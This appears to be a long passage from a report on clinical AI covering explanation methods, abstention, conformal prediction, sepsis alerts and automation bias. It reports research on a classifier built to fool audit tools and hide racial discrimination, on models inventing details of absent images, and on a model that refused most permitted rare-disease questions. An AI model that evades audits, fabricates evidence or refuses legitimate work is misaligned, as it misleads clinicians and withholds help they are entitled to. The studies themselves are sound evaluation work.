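A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to mark the areas that influenced the model most. In the simplest method, the model first gives the image a score S, for example for pneumonia. Software then works out how much S would change if one pixel, x_i, became slightly brighter:

importance of pixel i = |∂S/∂x_i|

It does this for every pixel and colours those with the largest values. The resulting map is often speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Another common method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the neural network, where each of many small grids responds to a different pattern in the image. The software weights each grid by how strongly it affects S on average, then adds the grids together. It keeps only the positive values and enlarges the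 result to fit the image.

Heat maps can expose shortcuts, as when DeGrave and colleagues used them to find that their models were relying on text and markers at the edge of the X-ray. But a heat map shows which pixels influenced the model's output, not which feature in those pixels mattered. If the map highlights the lower left lung, the model may have responded to pneumonia, to fluid, or to a wire lying across the patient's chest. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume it was pneumonia.

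Some saliency maps barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones, so that it could no longer recognise anything. Maps from some methods hardly changed, although simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Adriel Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods and found that all were worse than radiologists at locating the abnormality. It is hard to tell whether the method or the model is at fault, because a map that highlights the wrong area may accurately show which part of the image the model used.

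Explanations can also be less reliable for some groups than others. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* describes a system that rates surgeons' skill from video and highlights the moments behind its rating. For needle handling, its highlights were less reliable when the patient had a larger prostate.

For models that use a patient's record, the usual explanation is a list of inputs with a number beside each. Many of these numbers are Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing a payment fairly among people who earned it together. Suppose a sepsis model uses only pulse and temperature, and its average score is 10. The transplant patient from earlier has a fast pulse and a normal temperature. To calculate the model's score from only one of these facts, the software fills in the other with values from many other patients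 and averages the resulting scores. The score is 20 with only her pulse, 5 with only her temperature, and 6 with both.

| Order in which the software adds the facts | Effect of fast pulse | Effect of normal temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse, then temperature | +10 | −14 |
| Temperature, then pulse | +1 | −5 |
| Average | +5.5 | −9.5 |

The two averages add up to −4, the difference between her score of 6 and the average of 10. This explanation is useful because the nurse can see from it that the score is low because of a normal temperature. A nurse who knows that transplant drugs can hide a fever has good reason to ignore the score.

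However, the list can only include information the model uses. If the patient's drugs are not an input, the nurse has to think of them herself. The numbers also depend on whose records the software uses to fill in the missing facts. Epic's second version has 66 features, which gives about 7 × 10^19 combinations, so software has to estimate the values or use the model's structure to calculate them.

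Replacing some of a patient's data with other people's also creates patients who could not exist, such as a newborn with an 80-year-old's blood pressure. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this to show that two popular explanation methods can miss discrimination. They built a classifier that discriminated by race on real people's data but not on the artificial data. A vendor is unlikely to do this on purpose, but because it is possible, an explanation supplied with a product can't replace an independent test.

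### Whether a hospital needs to understand the model

Rudin thinks hospitals should not use black boxes for serious decisions. She argues that an explanation produced by separate software must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure, many models usually perform about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple. Hospitals already use some simple models, including the 2HELPS2B score, which a learning algorithm derived from recordings of brain activity. It estimates the risk of a seizure by adding up points for six findings.

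*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) provides the best argument for using models whose reasoning can be inspected. It describes a readable model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have sent home people at high risk. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rule. A neural network trained on the same data could have learned the same rule and would still have passed an accuracy test, since patients with asthma did die less often.

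In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that if a black box makes fewer errors than a readable model, insisting on the readable one harms the patients affected by its extra errors. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. They accepted both drugs because trials showed that they helped. Doctors have also abandoned many treatments that had a convincing theory behind them but failed in trials.

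The comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. Lithium is the same chemical in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can change with the laboratory, the scanner and the billing rules. Drugs must also be shown to benefit patients, whereas hardly any cleared AI devices have been tested in outcome trials. Few products have even the proven accuracy that London's argument requires for the task in question.

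Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) share some of Rudin's distrust of added explanations, but the alternative they prefer is thorough validation in many settings and groups of patients. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, they argue that no current method can tell a doctor whether a particular decision is right for a particular patient. They still consider explanations useful for finding patterns across many cases. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* describes how to do this. A developer can compare the inputs that contributed most to false alerts with those that contributed most to true ones. If "admitted at night" keeps appearing among the false alerts, someone should find out why.

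Three kinds of evidence would help settle the argument. Developers could build the best readable model and the best black box from the same records, and compare them at hospitals that supplied none of those records. There is little reason to accept the black box unless it catches more septic patients for the same number of false alerts, but if it catches many more, following Rudin's position would mean more deaths. Trials could compare patients' outcomes with each type of model. Researchers could also plant a fault in a model to see whether clinicians find it more often when they have an explanation.

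Until someone has done this for a given task, the type of data is a reasonable guide to whether a readable model is practical. A vendor selling a black-box sepsis alert based on ordinary records should have to show how it improves on a readable score. Readable models are much harder to build for X-rays, so hospitals have to rely more on validation and on tests that alter the image.

### The Jabbour study

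Sarah Jabbour and colleagues planted such a fault in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose invented patients with acute respiratory failure. Each participant saw nine cases and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays.

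Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations made the bias visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The ordinary model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. This difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from roughly 3 points worse to 7 points better with explanations, so explanations may have recovered more than half of the loss or none of it.

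The study's setting may have made the explanations less effective. Participants answered an online survey about fictional patients, and most of them don't read X-rays for a living. A radiologist might have noticed immediately that a map was highlighting bone. But the clinicians who see these explanations on a ward would often have similar backgrounds to the participants and less time.

Later studies have tested other kinds of explanation with other doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The map's added benefit, about 7 more correct readings out of 875, was not statistically significant. Since the surgeons went through the three conditions in the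 same order, practice may account for some of the improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias.

That study didn't measure resistance to a biased model, and explanations could even weaken that resistance. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* discusses the "white box paradox", in which a convincing explanation makes people trust wrong advice more. Researchers can test for this by supplying explanations they know to be wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling the reasons given for an insulin dose without telling the doctors. If doctors are as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they can't be using the reasons to judge the dose. Ten cases are too few to measure this properly, but a hospital could run the same test cheaply before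 paying extra for a product with explanations.

### Whether a language model's reasons caused its answer

Language models can generate explanations in ordinary sentences, which are easier to follow than a heat map. Some write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and a doctor may take this as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

Asadi and colleagues found clear cases in which a model's explanation can't be an accurate account of how it reached its answer. They asked models about images that they had not supplied, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing heart tracings and skin photographs, its most common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. The small text-only model that beat the radiologists also wrote explanations, some of them indistinguishable from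 those written by people, but it never received an X-ray, so nothing in one can have caused its answers.

A model that invents reasons when it has no image might still give accurate ones when it receives the image. But both kinds read the same, so nobody can tell from the text which is which. Lotfinia and colleagues mention earlier research in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, gave a flawed rationale for more than a third of its correct answers, most often because it had misread the image.

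Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the evidence its explanation mentions by altering that evidence. If the explanation for a pneumonia diagnosis mentions a shadow in the lower left lung, they can black out the shadow and run the model again. If the diagnosis stays the same, the shadow was probably not necessary to it. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out areas that radiologists had marked and, for comparison, equal areas elsewhere. The models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked area than in correct answers that did not, so their stated confidence did not indicate whether an answer was based on the right evidence.

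A model's written reasons can still help a doctor, even if they played no part in producing the answer, because the doctor can check them. A radiologist who reads "shadow in the lower left lung" can look for the shadow. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested this with 101 radiologists and GPT-4, and those who saw the step-by-step reasoning did better than those who saw only a diagnosis. A patient using a chatbot at home usually can't check the reasons, and may be persuaded by a description of something that isn't there.

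### What to demand when the model stays closed

American hospitals have recently lost a source of information about these products. From January 2025, certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. These included who developed and funded it, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, and how well it performed. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), from the federal health-technology office ONC, encouraged clinicians to use the source attributes and to ask their managers and vendors for them.

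ONC has now dropped the requirement, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports ONC's reasons, which were that clinicians rarely opened the information, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for anti-discrimination rules.

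A large majority of those who commented during the public consultation opposed the change. A nurse on a night shift probably never read the list, but some commenters said its real readers were the people who choose products and check their safety. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Many record-based tools also fall outside FDA review, so the FDA will not fill the gap for those tools. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules, but it is unclear whether new disclosure duties will follow, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

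For now, a hospital that wants this information has to require it in the contract. Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical devices, told a conference in November 2026, "There can't be any black boxes." Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he compared the disclosure he wants from suppliers to a nutrition label. A vendor could provide such a label without publishing its formula. For a sepsis alert, the vendor should renew the label with every update, and it should cover at least the following.

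| What to demand | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Training population: hospitals, years, ages, and how the data define sepsis | The model has hardly seen anyone over 80 |
| Inputs: every item the model uses, and what it does when one is missing | Antibiotic orders are an input, or transplant drugs are not |
| Exclusions: the patients left out of training and testing, and why | The test left out patients with no blood count |
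| Subgroup results: sensitivity and PPV for each group, with the number of septic patients | "No difference by age" rests on nine young patients |
| Behaviour under changed inputs | The score depends on something that has nothing to do with sepsis |

Vendors are least likely to have a careful analysis of how the model behaves when its inputs change, which Challen and colleagues regarded as necessary for finding bias in black boxes that don't work on images. A hospital can do a simple version itself if the contract gives it a test copy of the model. It can take the records of, say, 100 septic patients whom the alert flagged, delete the antibiotic orders, and run the model again. If only 60 are still flagged, the other 40 alerts depended on a doctor having already acted. The hospital can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the ward's name, and check that the scores stay the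 same, or raise a normal lactate to a dangerous level and check that they go up.

The altered records should still describe patients who could exist, so a doctor should review them first. A model may behave strangely when given a temperature of 40°C and a pulse of 50, but that is weak evidence of how it behaves with real patients.

If the vendor refuses to provide a test copy, the hospital can use its silent trial to compare each patient's score just before and just after the first antibiotic order. A jump suggests that the score depends on the doctors' decision to treat. New blood results often arrive at about the same time and could also change the score, so the hospital should look most closely at patients whose records show no other change.

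## Making the software stop when it should not answer

A sepsis model that uses 66 items from the patient's record will often lack some of them. Suppose nobody has measured a patient's blood lactate, which tends to rise in severe sepsis. Many models need a number in every field, so the software fills the gap, often with the average for earlier patients. The score then comes out low partly because nobody did the test, and a nurse may well find it reassuring. This is an example of what Challen and colleagues list as unsafe failure. They say a system with too little information or confidence should refuse to make a prediction.

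Software fails silently if it fills in a normal value for a missing lactate result without telling anyone. It fails safe if it shows a blank and the reason for it, so that a nurse knows to examine the patient. It fails over if it switches to a backup, such as a simpler score that needs only pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. A backup still provides some protection, as long as it doesn't depend on the same missing result and the screen shows which score is in use.

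### When a referral is worth its cost

The software should abstain only when a wrong answer would cost more than referring the case to a person. Let e be the probability that the software is wrong about a case, and h the probability that a human reader would be wrong about it. C_error is the cost of an error and C_reading the cost of one extra reading. The software should refer the case when:

e × C_error > C_reading + h × C_error

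C. K. Chow worked out the basic version of this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), using the same penalty for every referral.

In an invented example, software reads 1,000 scans. It is confident about 900 and gets 2% of them wrong. It is unsure about the other 100 and would get 20% of them wrong. Human readers get 5% of each group wrong.

| Policy | Errors on the 900 | Errors on the 100 | Total errors | Extra readings |
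|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software answers everything | 18 | 20 | 38 | 0 |
| Readers take the 100 uncertain scans | 18 | 5 | 23 | 100 |
| Readers take everything | 45 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |

Referring the 100 uncertain scans to the readers prevents 15 errors, or one for every 6.7 extra readings. This is worthwhile if preventing one error justifies about seven extra readings. Referring every scan produces more errors than referring none, because the readers make more errors than the software on the scans it is confident about.

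The example assumes that the readers are highly accurate, but scans that are hard for software are often hard for people too. If the readers also got 20% of the uncertain scans wrong, the hospital would pay for 100 readings and gain nothing. Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, describe a knee scan in which metal from an earlier operation distorts the image. They want the software to recognise this and alert a person, but warn that too many alerts lead to alarm fatigue.

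Some systems learn when to refer a case to a clinician. Developers train them on past cases that record both the software's answer and the clinician's, so that each new case goes to whichever is more likely to be right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) tested this on stored British mammograms. Compared with the usual two readers, the system cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. But such a system also learns the strengths of particular readers, which may no longer apply when the staff changes.

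### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

The referral rule needs an estimate of e for each patient. Ordinary code can catch the most obvious problems, such as a pulse of 700, a temperature in the wrong units, or a knee X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model. It can't catch a record like the transplant patient's, in which every value is plausible and only the combination is rare.

Calibrated confidence helps with borderline cases. When a calibrated model gives an answer with 80% confidence, the hospital can use 20% as e. However, calibration describes an average over the patients used to check it. As Varshney pointed out, a model can give an answer with high confidence for a patient unlike any of them. Developers therefore add a separate measure of unfamiliarity, such as the patient's distance from the most similar patients in the training data, or the disagreement among several models trained on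 different samples.

Conformal prediction is a way of turning a model's confidence into a decision to answer or refer, with a guarantee attached. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, give one version of the method. Each possible answer y for patient x gets a score:

s(x, y) = 1 − f(x)_y

Here f(x)_y is the probability that the model assigns to that answer, so a low probability gives a high score. Suppose a hospital wants 90% reliability and has 99 past patients whose outcomes it knows. It calculates the score of the correct answer for each patient and takes the 90th smallest score as its limit. If the limit is 0.85, the software keeps every answer with a probability of at least 15%. For a new patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 5%, only "no sepsis" remains, and the software gives that answer. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, both answers remain,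 and the software refers her.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the remaining answers will include the correct one at least 90% of the time. Her correct answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those places fall within the limit. This holds even for a poor model, though a poor model leaves more patients with two possible answers and so refers more of them.

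The 90% is an average over all patients, so it can hide frequent errors in a small group. Software that kept only "no sepsis" for every patient would reach 90% and miss every case, like the sepsis alert that never fires. Setting separate limits for septic and well patients prevents this.

### Why the guarantee fails under distribution shift

Suppose transplant patients make up 2% of the patients used to set the limit. The software keeps the correct answer for 40% of them and for 91% of everyone else, an average of 90%. At a transplant centre where they make up 30% of patients, the average falls to 76%. Nothing on the screen changes, and the vendor can still truthfully say that the method guarantees 90% for patients like those in the original data. Because the guarantee depends on that similarity, it can fail when new patients differ from the original ones, which is when the hospital most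 needs the software to stop.

Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed a correction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. It gives each past patient a weight equal to how common such patients are at the new hospital divided by how common they were at the old one. In the example, a transplant patient gets a weight of 0.30/0.02, or 15, and anyone else gets 0.70/0.98, or about 0.7. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and there is no concept shift, meaning that the same findings carry the same risk in both places. The method works poorly when the old data contain few patients of a kind that is much more common at the new hospital. With only two transplant patients among the 99, for example, the limit would depend heavily on those two.

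Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted error rate α after each patient instead:

α_new = α_old + γ × (α_target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the software excluded the correct answer for the last patient and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. After a miss, α falls and the software keeps more answers, so it refers more patients. Over a long run the error rate returns to its target whatever the shift, but only after the software has made errors on patients. The method also requires data on which answers were wrong, so it can't adjust for sepsis that nobody diagnosed.

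### A sepsis model that can say it doesn't know

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model with a form of conformal prediction built in. The software condenses a patient's record into a short list of numbers and compares it with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the record doesn't resemble either collection closely enough, the software labels it "indeterminate" and gives no score.

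The researchers tested COMPOSER on stored records from emergency departments and intensive care units at two American academic centres. The whole study included 515,720 patients. COMPOSER labelled as indeterminate about 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from septic patients. In the median patient group, 1.1% of septic patients received no score before sepsis because the software rejected every window.

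In intensive care at the second centre, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one an hour instead of six. Abstention probably does not explain the whole difference, because COMPOSER also had a special method for handling missing data. The reported PPV rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is odd given such a large fall in false alarms.

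Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. This matters more than the statistics, because if neither patient sets off an alert, a nurse will treat both as low-risk and the abstention won't protect anyone. The researchers suggest separating cases with a lot of missing data from the rest, so that staff know to order the missing tests.

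*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER that uses a language model as a backup. When a patient's score falls in an uncertain middle range, the language model considers 19 conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that look like it. This helps only if the language model is reliable for patients whose COMPOSER scores were uncertain.

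### Septic patients without a blood count

Epic advised a simpler rule for its second sepsis model, which was to discard scores from the first hour of a patient's evaluation if no complete blood count was available. Epic had found that these scores varied too much. Wong and colleagues followed this advice at four health systems, so they had to leave out every patient who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count.

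They set the alert threshold to catch 60% of the septic patients who remained. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the sensitivity if the excluded patients count as missed.

| Health system | Septic encounters excluded | Sensitivity among the rest | Sensitivity among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 30.1% | 60% | 42% |
| Oregon | 15.4% | 60% | 51% |
| Emory | 9.8% | 60% | 54% |
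| MetroHealth | 20.0% | 60% | 48% |

Discarding an unreliable score is reasonable, but someone still needs to look for sepsis. That falls to the emergency department's triage nurse and doctors, who may not know that the software isn't helping them yet. Many of these patients were probably visibly ill when they arrived, so the staff might have learned nothing new from an alert. A hospital can check this by finding the septic patients in its silent trial who had no blood count and measuring how long each waited for antibiotics.

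Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw blood and run the test. A hospital with a slow laboratory therefore gets less protection from the same product. As they describe it, the rule also covers only the first hour, so a patient whose blood count is still missing in the second hour gets a score.

A hospital that uses the model should make it clear to staff when there is no score. The screen could show "no score, blood count not back" and the time since arrival, and a named nurse could check each of these patients at the bedside. The vendor could also reduce abstentions by calculating the score twice, with the lowest and the highest plausible blood counts. If both scores are on the same side of the threshold, the missing result would not change the alert.

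### Safe states and the Therac-25

When a sepsis alert system stops giving answers, the ward returns to ordinary care, which is tolerably safe, at least if staff still remember how to look for sepsis themselves. But stopping may be either the best or the worst response for a machine that treats patients.

| System | If it stops | Safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Staff get no warning | A visible notice, and checks by a named nurse |
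| Radiotherapy beam | The patient misses part of a dose | Off |
| Morphine infusion | Pain returns | Usually off, with an alarm |
| Noradrenaline infusion, which keeps up blood pressure | Blood pressure can collapse within minutes | The last safe rate, with an urgent alarm |

Designers have to choose a safe state for each use and make sure that the machine can reach it when the software has failed. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the classic example of a failure to do this. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which are independent circuits and mechanical parts that prevent the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The designers of the Therac-25 left much of this protection to software.

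Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died from them. At a clinic in Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. The software did not register the correction properly, and the machine fired a beam far stronger than the treatment required. It then stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and indicating an underdose. The operator, who was used to frequent harmless stops, pressed the key to continue, which gave the patient a second overdose. The Therac-20 had the same software error, but its hardware interlocks prevented overdoses, and the error only blew fuses.

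The Therac-25 did stop, but its message was no use to the operator, who could restart the beam with a single key. A fail-safe for clinical AI should have some part that doesn't rely on the model, such as a maximum dose set in the pump itself, and when it stops the software, it should show staff a reason they can act on. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers should first design a hazard out, then add protective measures to the device, and only then turn to warnings and training. Software that doesn't show first-hour scores is therefore a stronger safeguard than an instruction in the manual for nurses to ignore them. AAMI 34971 (2023), a companion guide, applies the standard to machine learning.

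### Whether language models decline to answer

Language models, like other software, can give an answer even when the evidence is incomplete. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 clinical scores that have fixed rules. One of them, CHADS2, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and a total of two or more means high risk. A patient who has had a stroke is therefore at high risk even if her blood pressure is unknown. If a patient has diabetes and no other known risk factor, and his blood pressure is missing, his total could be one or two, so the right answer is that there isn't yet enough information to tell whether he is at high risk.

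The researchers gave eight models cases of both kinds, using only scores that each model could explain correctly. They also tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the model to choose "unable to determine" when unsure. The table shows the share of correct responses for four of the models.

| Model | Too little information, plain prompt | Too little information, cautious prompt | Enough information, plain prompt | Enough information, cautious prompt |
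|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% | 77% | 93% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 86% | 81% | 62% |

The cautious prompt made all eight models better at declining, but some, including Llama, also began to decline cases they could have answered. Of the 125 errors the models made when reasoning step by step without the cautious prompt, 102 came from assuming a plausible value for the missing item, much as a sepsis model does with a missing lactate. Asking the models to check their own answers didn't help. Because these scores follow fixed rules, a few lines of ordinary code could calculate the lowest and highest possible totals without making this mistake.

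Machcha and colleagues found that adding an "abstain" option to multiple-choice questions increased models' uncertainty far more than removing essential facts did. Examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and a "thinking" mode slightly reduced abstention. On questions with missing facts, one model abstained in 13% of the cases where human annotators thought it should. That figure is rough, because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions and 5 correct abstentions out of 38.

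The amount of text a model receives also matters. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested four models on questions about long patient histories. On questions the history could not answer, the models were right 14.8% of the time when given the whole history and 33.5% when software first selected passages related in meaning. But that method also left out information the models needed. They answered 50.2% of the answerable questions correctly using it, compared with 63.1% using a mixed method that did almost as well on the unanswerable ones.

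A model that declines to answer can also change its response when a user argues. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) replaced the images in 60 medical exam questions with blanks. The model pointed out the blank image in 35 of them but declined to answer only 4 to 6, and it abandoned those refusals when the researchers pressed it. A doctor who insists on an answer could therefore get one even when the image is missing.

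Asadi and colleagues found that models invent descriptions of missing images, and they warn that a failed upload can cause this with no sign to the user. Instructions of the kind commonly used in testing raised the rate of invented descriptions to 90–100% for most models. But a missing image is easy to detect, so a hospital can solve this outside the model. A separate program can check that a readable image of the right type has arrived, and block the request if it hasn't. This check is the software equivalent of a hardware interlock, and it works regardless of the model's confidence.

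Giving a model more ways to abstain doesn't necessarily make it safer. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models choose between diagnosing a patient, asking for one more fact and passing the case to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic patients, each presented at four stages of completeness, which gave 200 cases. Qwen, Gemini and GPT disagreed on what to do in 137 of them. Qwen asked for more information in half the cases where the patient's information was already complete. Compared with a version that could only diagnose or abstain, the three-way choice reduced Qwen's wrong diagnoses from 32 to 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while its correct diagnoses fell from 105 to 78. The data don't include the right choice for each patient, so the study can't show which model stopped at the right times most often.

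Models can also refuse for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in a standard medical exam set and 99.4% of those in a test on rare diseases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none. Of the exam questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, 83% were answered correctly by all three other models. Most of its refusals on the exam were in basic science, and on the rare-disease test it refused questions about inherited metabolic disorders far more often than questions about autoimmune diseases in adults.

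According to Anthropic's documentation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would take over blocked questions. In all 1,945 refusals, the system still listed Fable 5 as the responding model, though the researchers caution that this label may not reveal everything about the routing. On the rare-disease test, every refusal came back empty, so a doctor using such a connection would have received a blank instead of the backup answer.

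A hospital can test all of this with its own cases before relying on a language model. It could submit 50 complete questions, the same 50 with one essential result removed, and the same 50 with the image missing. It should count unnecessary refusals in the first set and answers in the other two, then repeat the test with a user who insists on an answer. It should also block the main model to see whether the backup responds and how long it takes.

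## Checking whether clinicians catch the system's errors

A clinician takes over the case when software declines to answer, and hospitals and vendors usually promise that a clinician will also review any answer it gives before it affects a patient. Regulators rely on this review too. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, note that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and that one of the FDA's guiding principles concerns how well the clinician and the AI perform as a team. But requiring a clinician to review each output does not show how many errors the clinician catches.

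Software can lead clinicians into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice, for example by ordering a biopsy of a healthy breast because the software marked it. In an error of omission, they miss something because the software missed it. Omissions are probably harder to prevent because the software gives the clinician no specific claim to question.

### How much a second look adds

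In an invented example, software reads the scans of 100 people with cancer and misses 10. A radiologist who finds 80% of cancers on her own would find 8 of those 10 and miss 2, if she read the scans as carefully as any others. If the word "normal" on the screen made her look less carefully, so that she found only 30%, she would miss 7.

| Who reads the scans | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
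| Radiologist alone | 80 | 20 |
| Software alone | 90 | 10 |
| Software, then a radiologist who relies on it | 93 | 7 |
| Software, then a radiologist who reads independently | 98 | 2 |

The table assumes that she accepts all the software's correct findings. A trial that compared the first row with the third would find 13 more cancers detected, which would give the hospital good reason to buy the software. It would not show that she now catches 3 of the software's 10 errors when she could catch 8. This is a reason for caution about the published research. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 121 reported positive results, but many took place in controlled settings, and researchers rarely tested patient safety or accountability. The last row is also optimistic, since a cancer that the software misses may be hard for people to see too. If the radiologist could find only half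 of the 10 unaided, the best possible total would be 95.

Better software makes her task harder. Suppose the 100 cancers are among 10,000 scans, and the software misses 10 of them and flags 500 healthy people. It calls 9,410 scans normal, and she would have to read 941 of those, on average, to find one missed cancer. If it missed only 5 cancers, she would have to read 1,881.

People often miss things they rarely see. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe showed this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a screening service's normal work, and the radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

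People are worse at checking an automated system when they have other work to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all of them. Busy people put less effort into checking a machine that is nearly always right, and a tired nurse has even less effort to spare.

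### Experiments with wrong advice

Mammogram readers' results with early detection software resembled the third row of the invented table. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues, 2004) examined cancers that the software had failed to mark. Readers who used the software found 21% of them, compared with 46% for readers without it.

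Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2023) tested both missed cancers and false alarms in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer, some with wrong results that supposedly came from AI. When the AI wrongly called an X-ray normal, the radiologists missed the cancer 33% of the time, compared with about 3% without AI. When it wrongly flagged an X-ray, they flagged it too 86% of the time, compared with 51% without AI. They missed 27% of cancers, instead of 33%, when told that the AI's result would be deleted rather than kept in the patient's file. Six readers are too few for much confidence in that difference, but it suggests that the prospect of a lawsuit may affect what radiologists report.

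Experience gives clinicians some protection against accepting the system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a purported AI system that suggested a category of suspicion for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, to win the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
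|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

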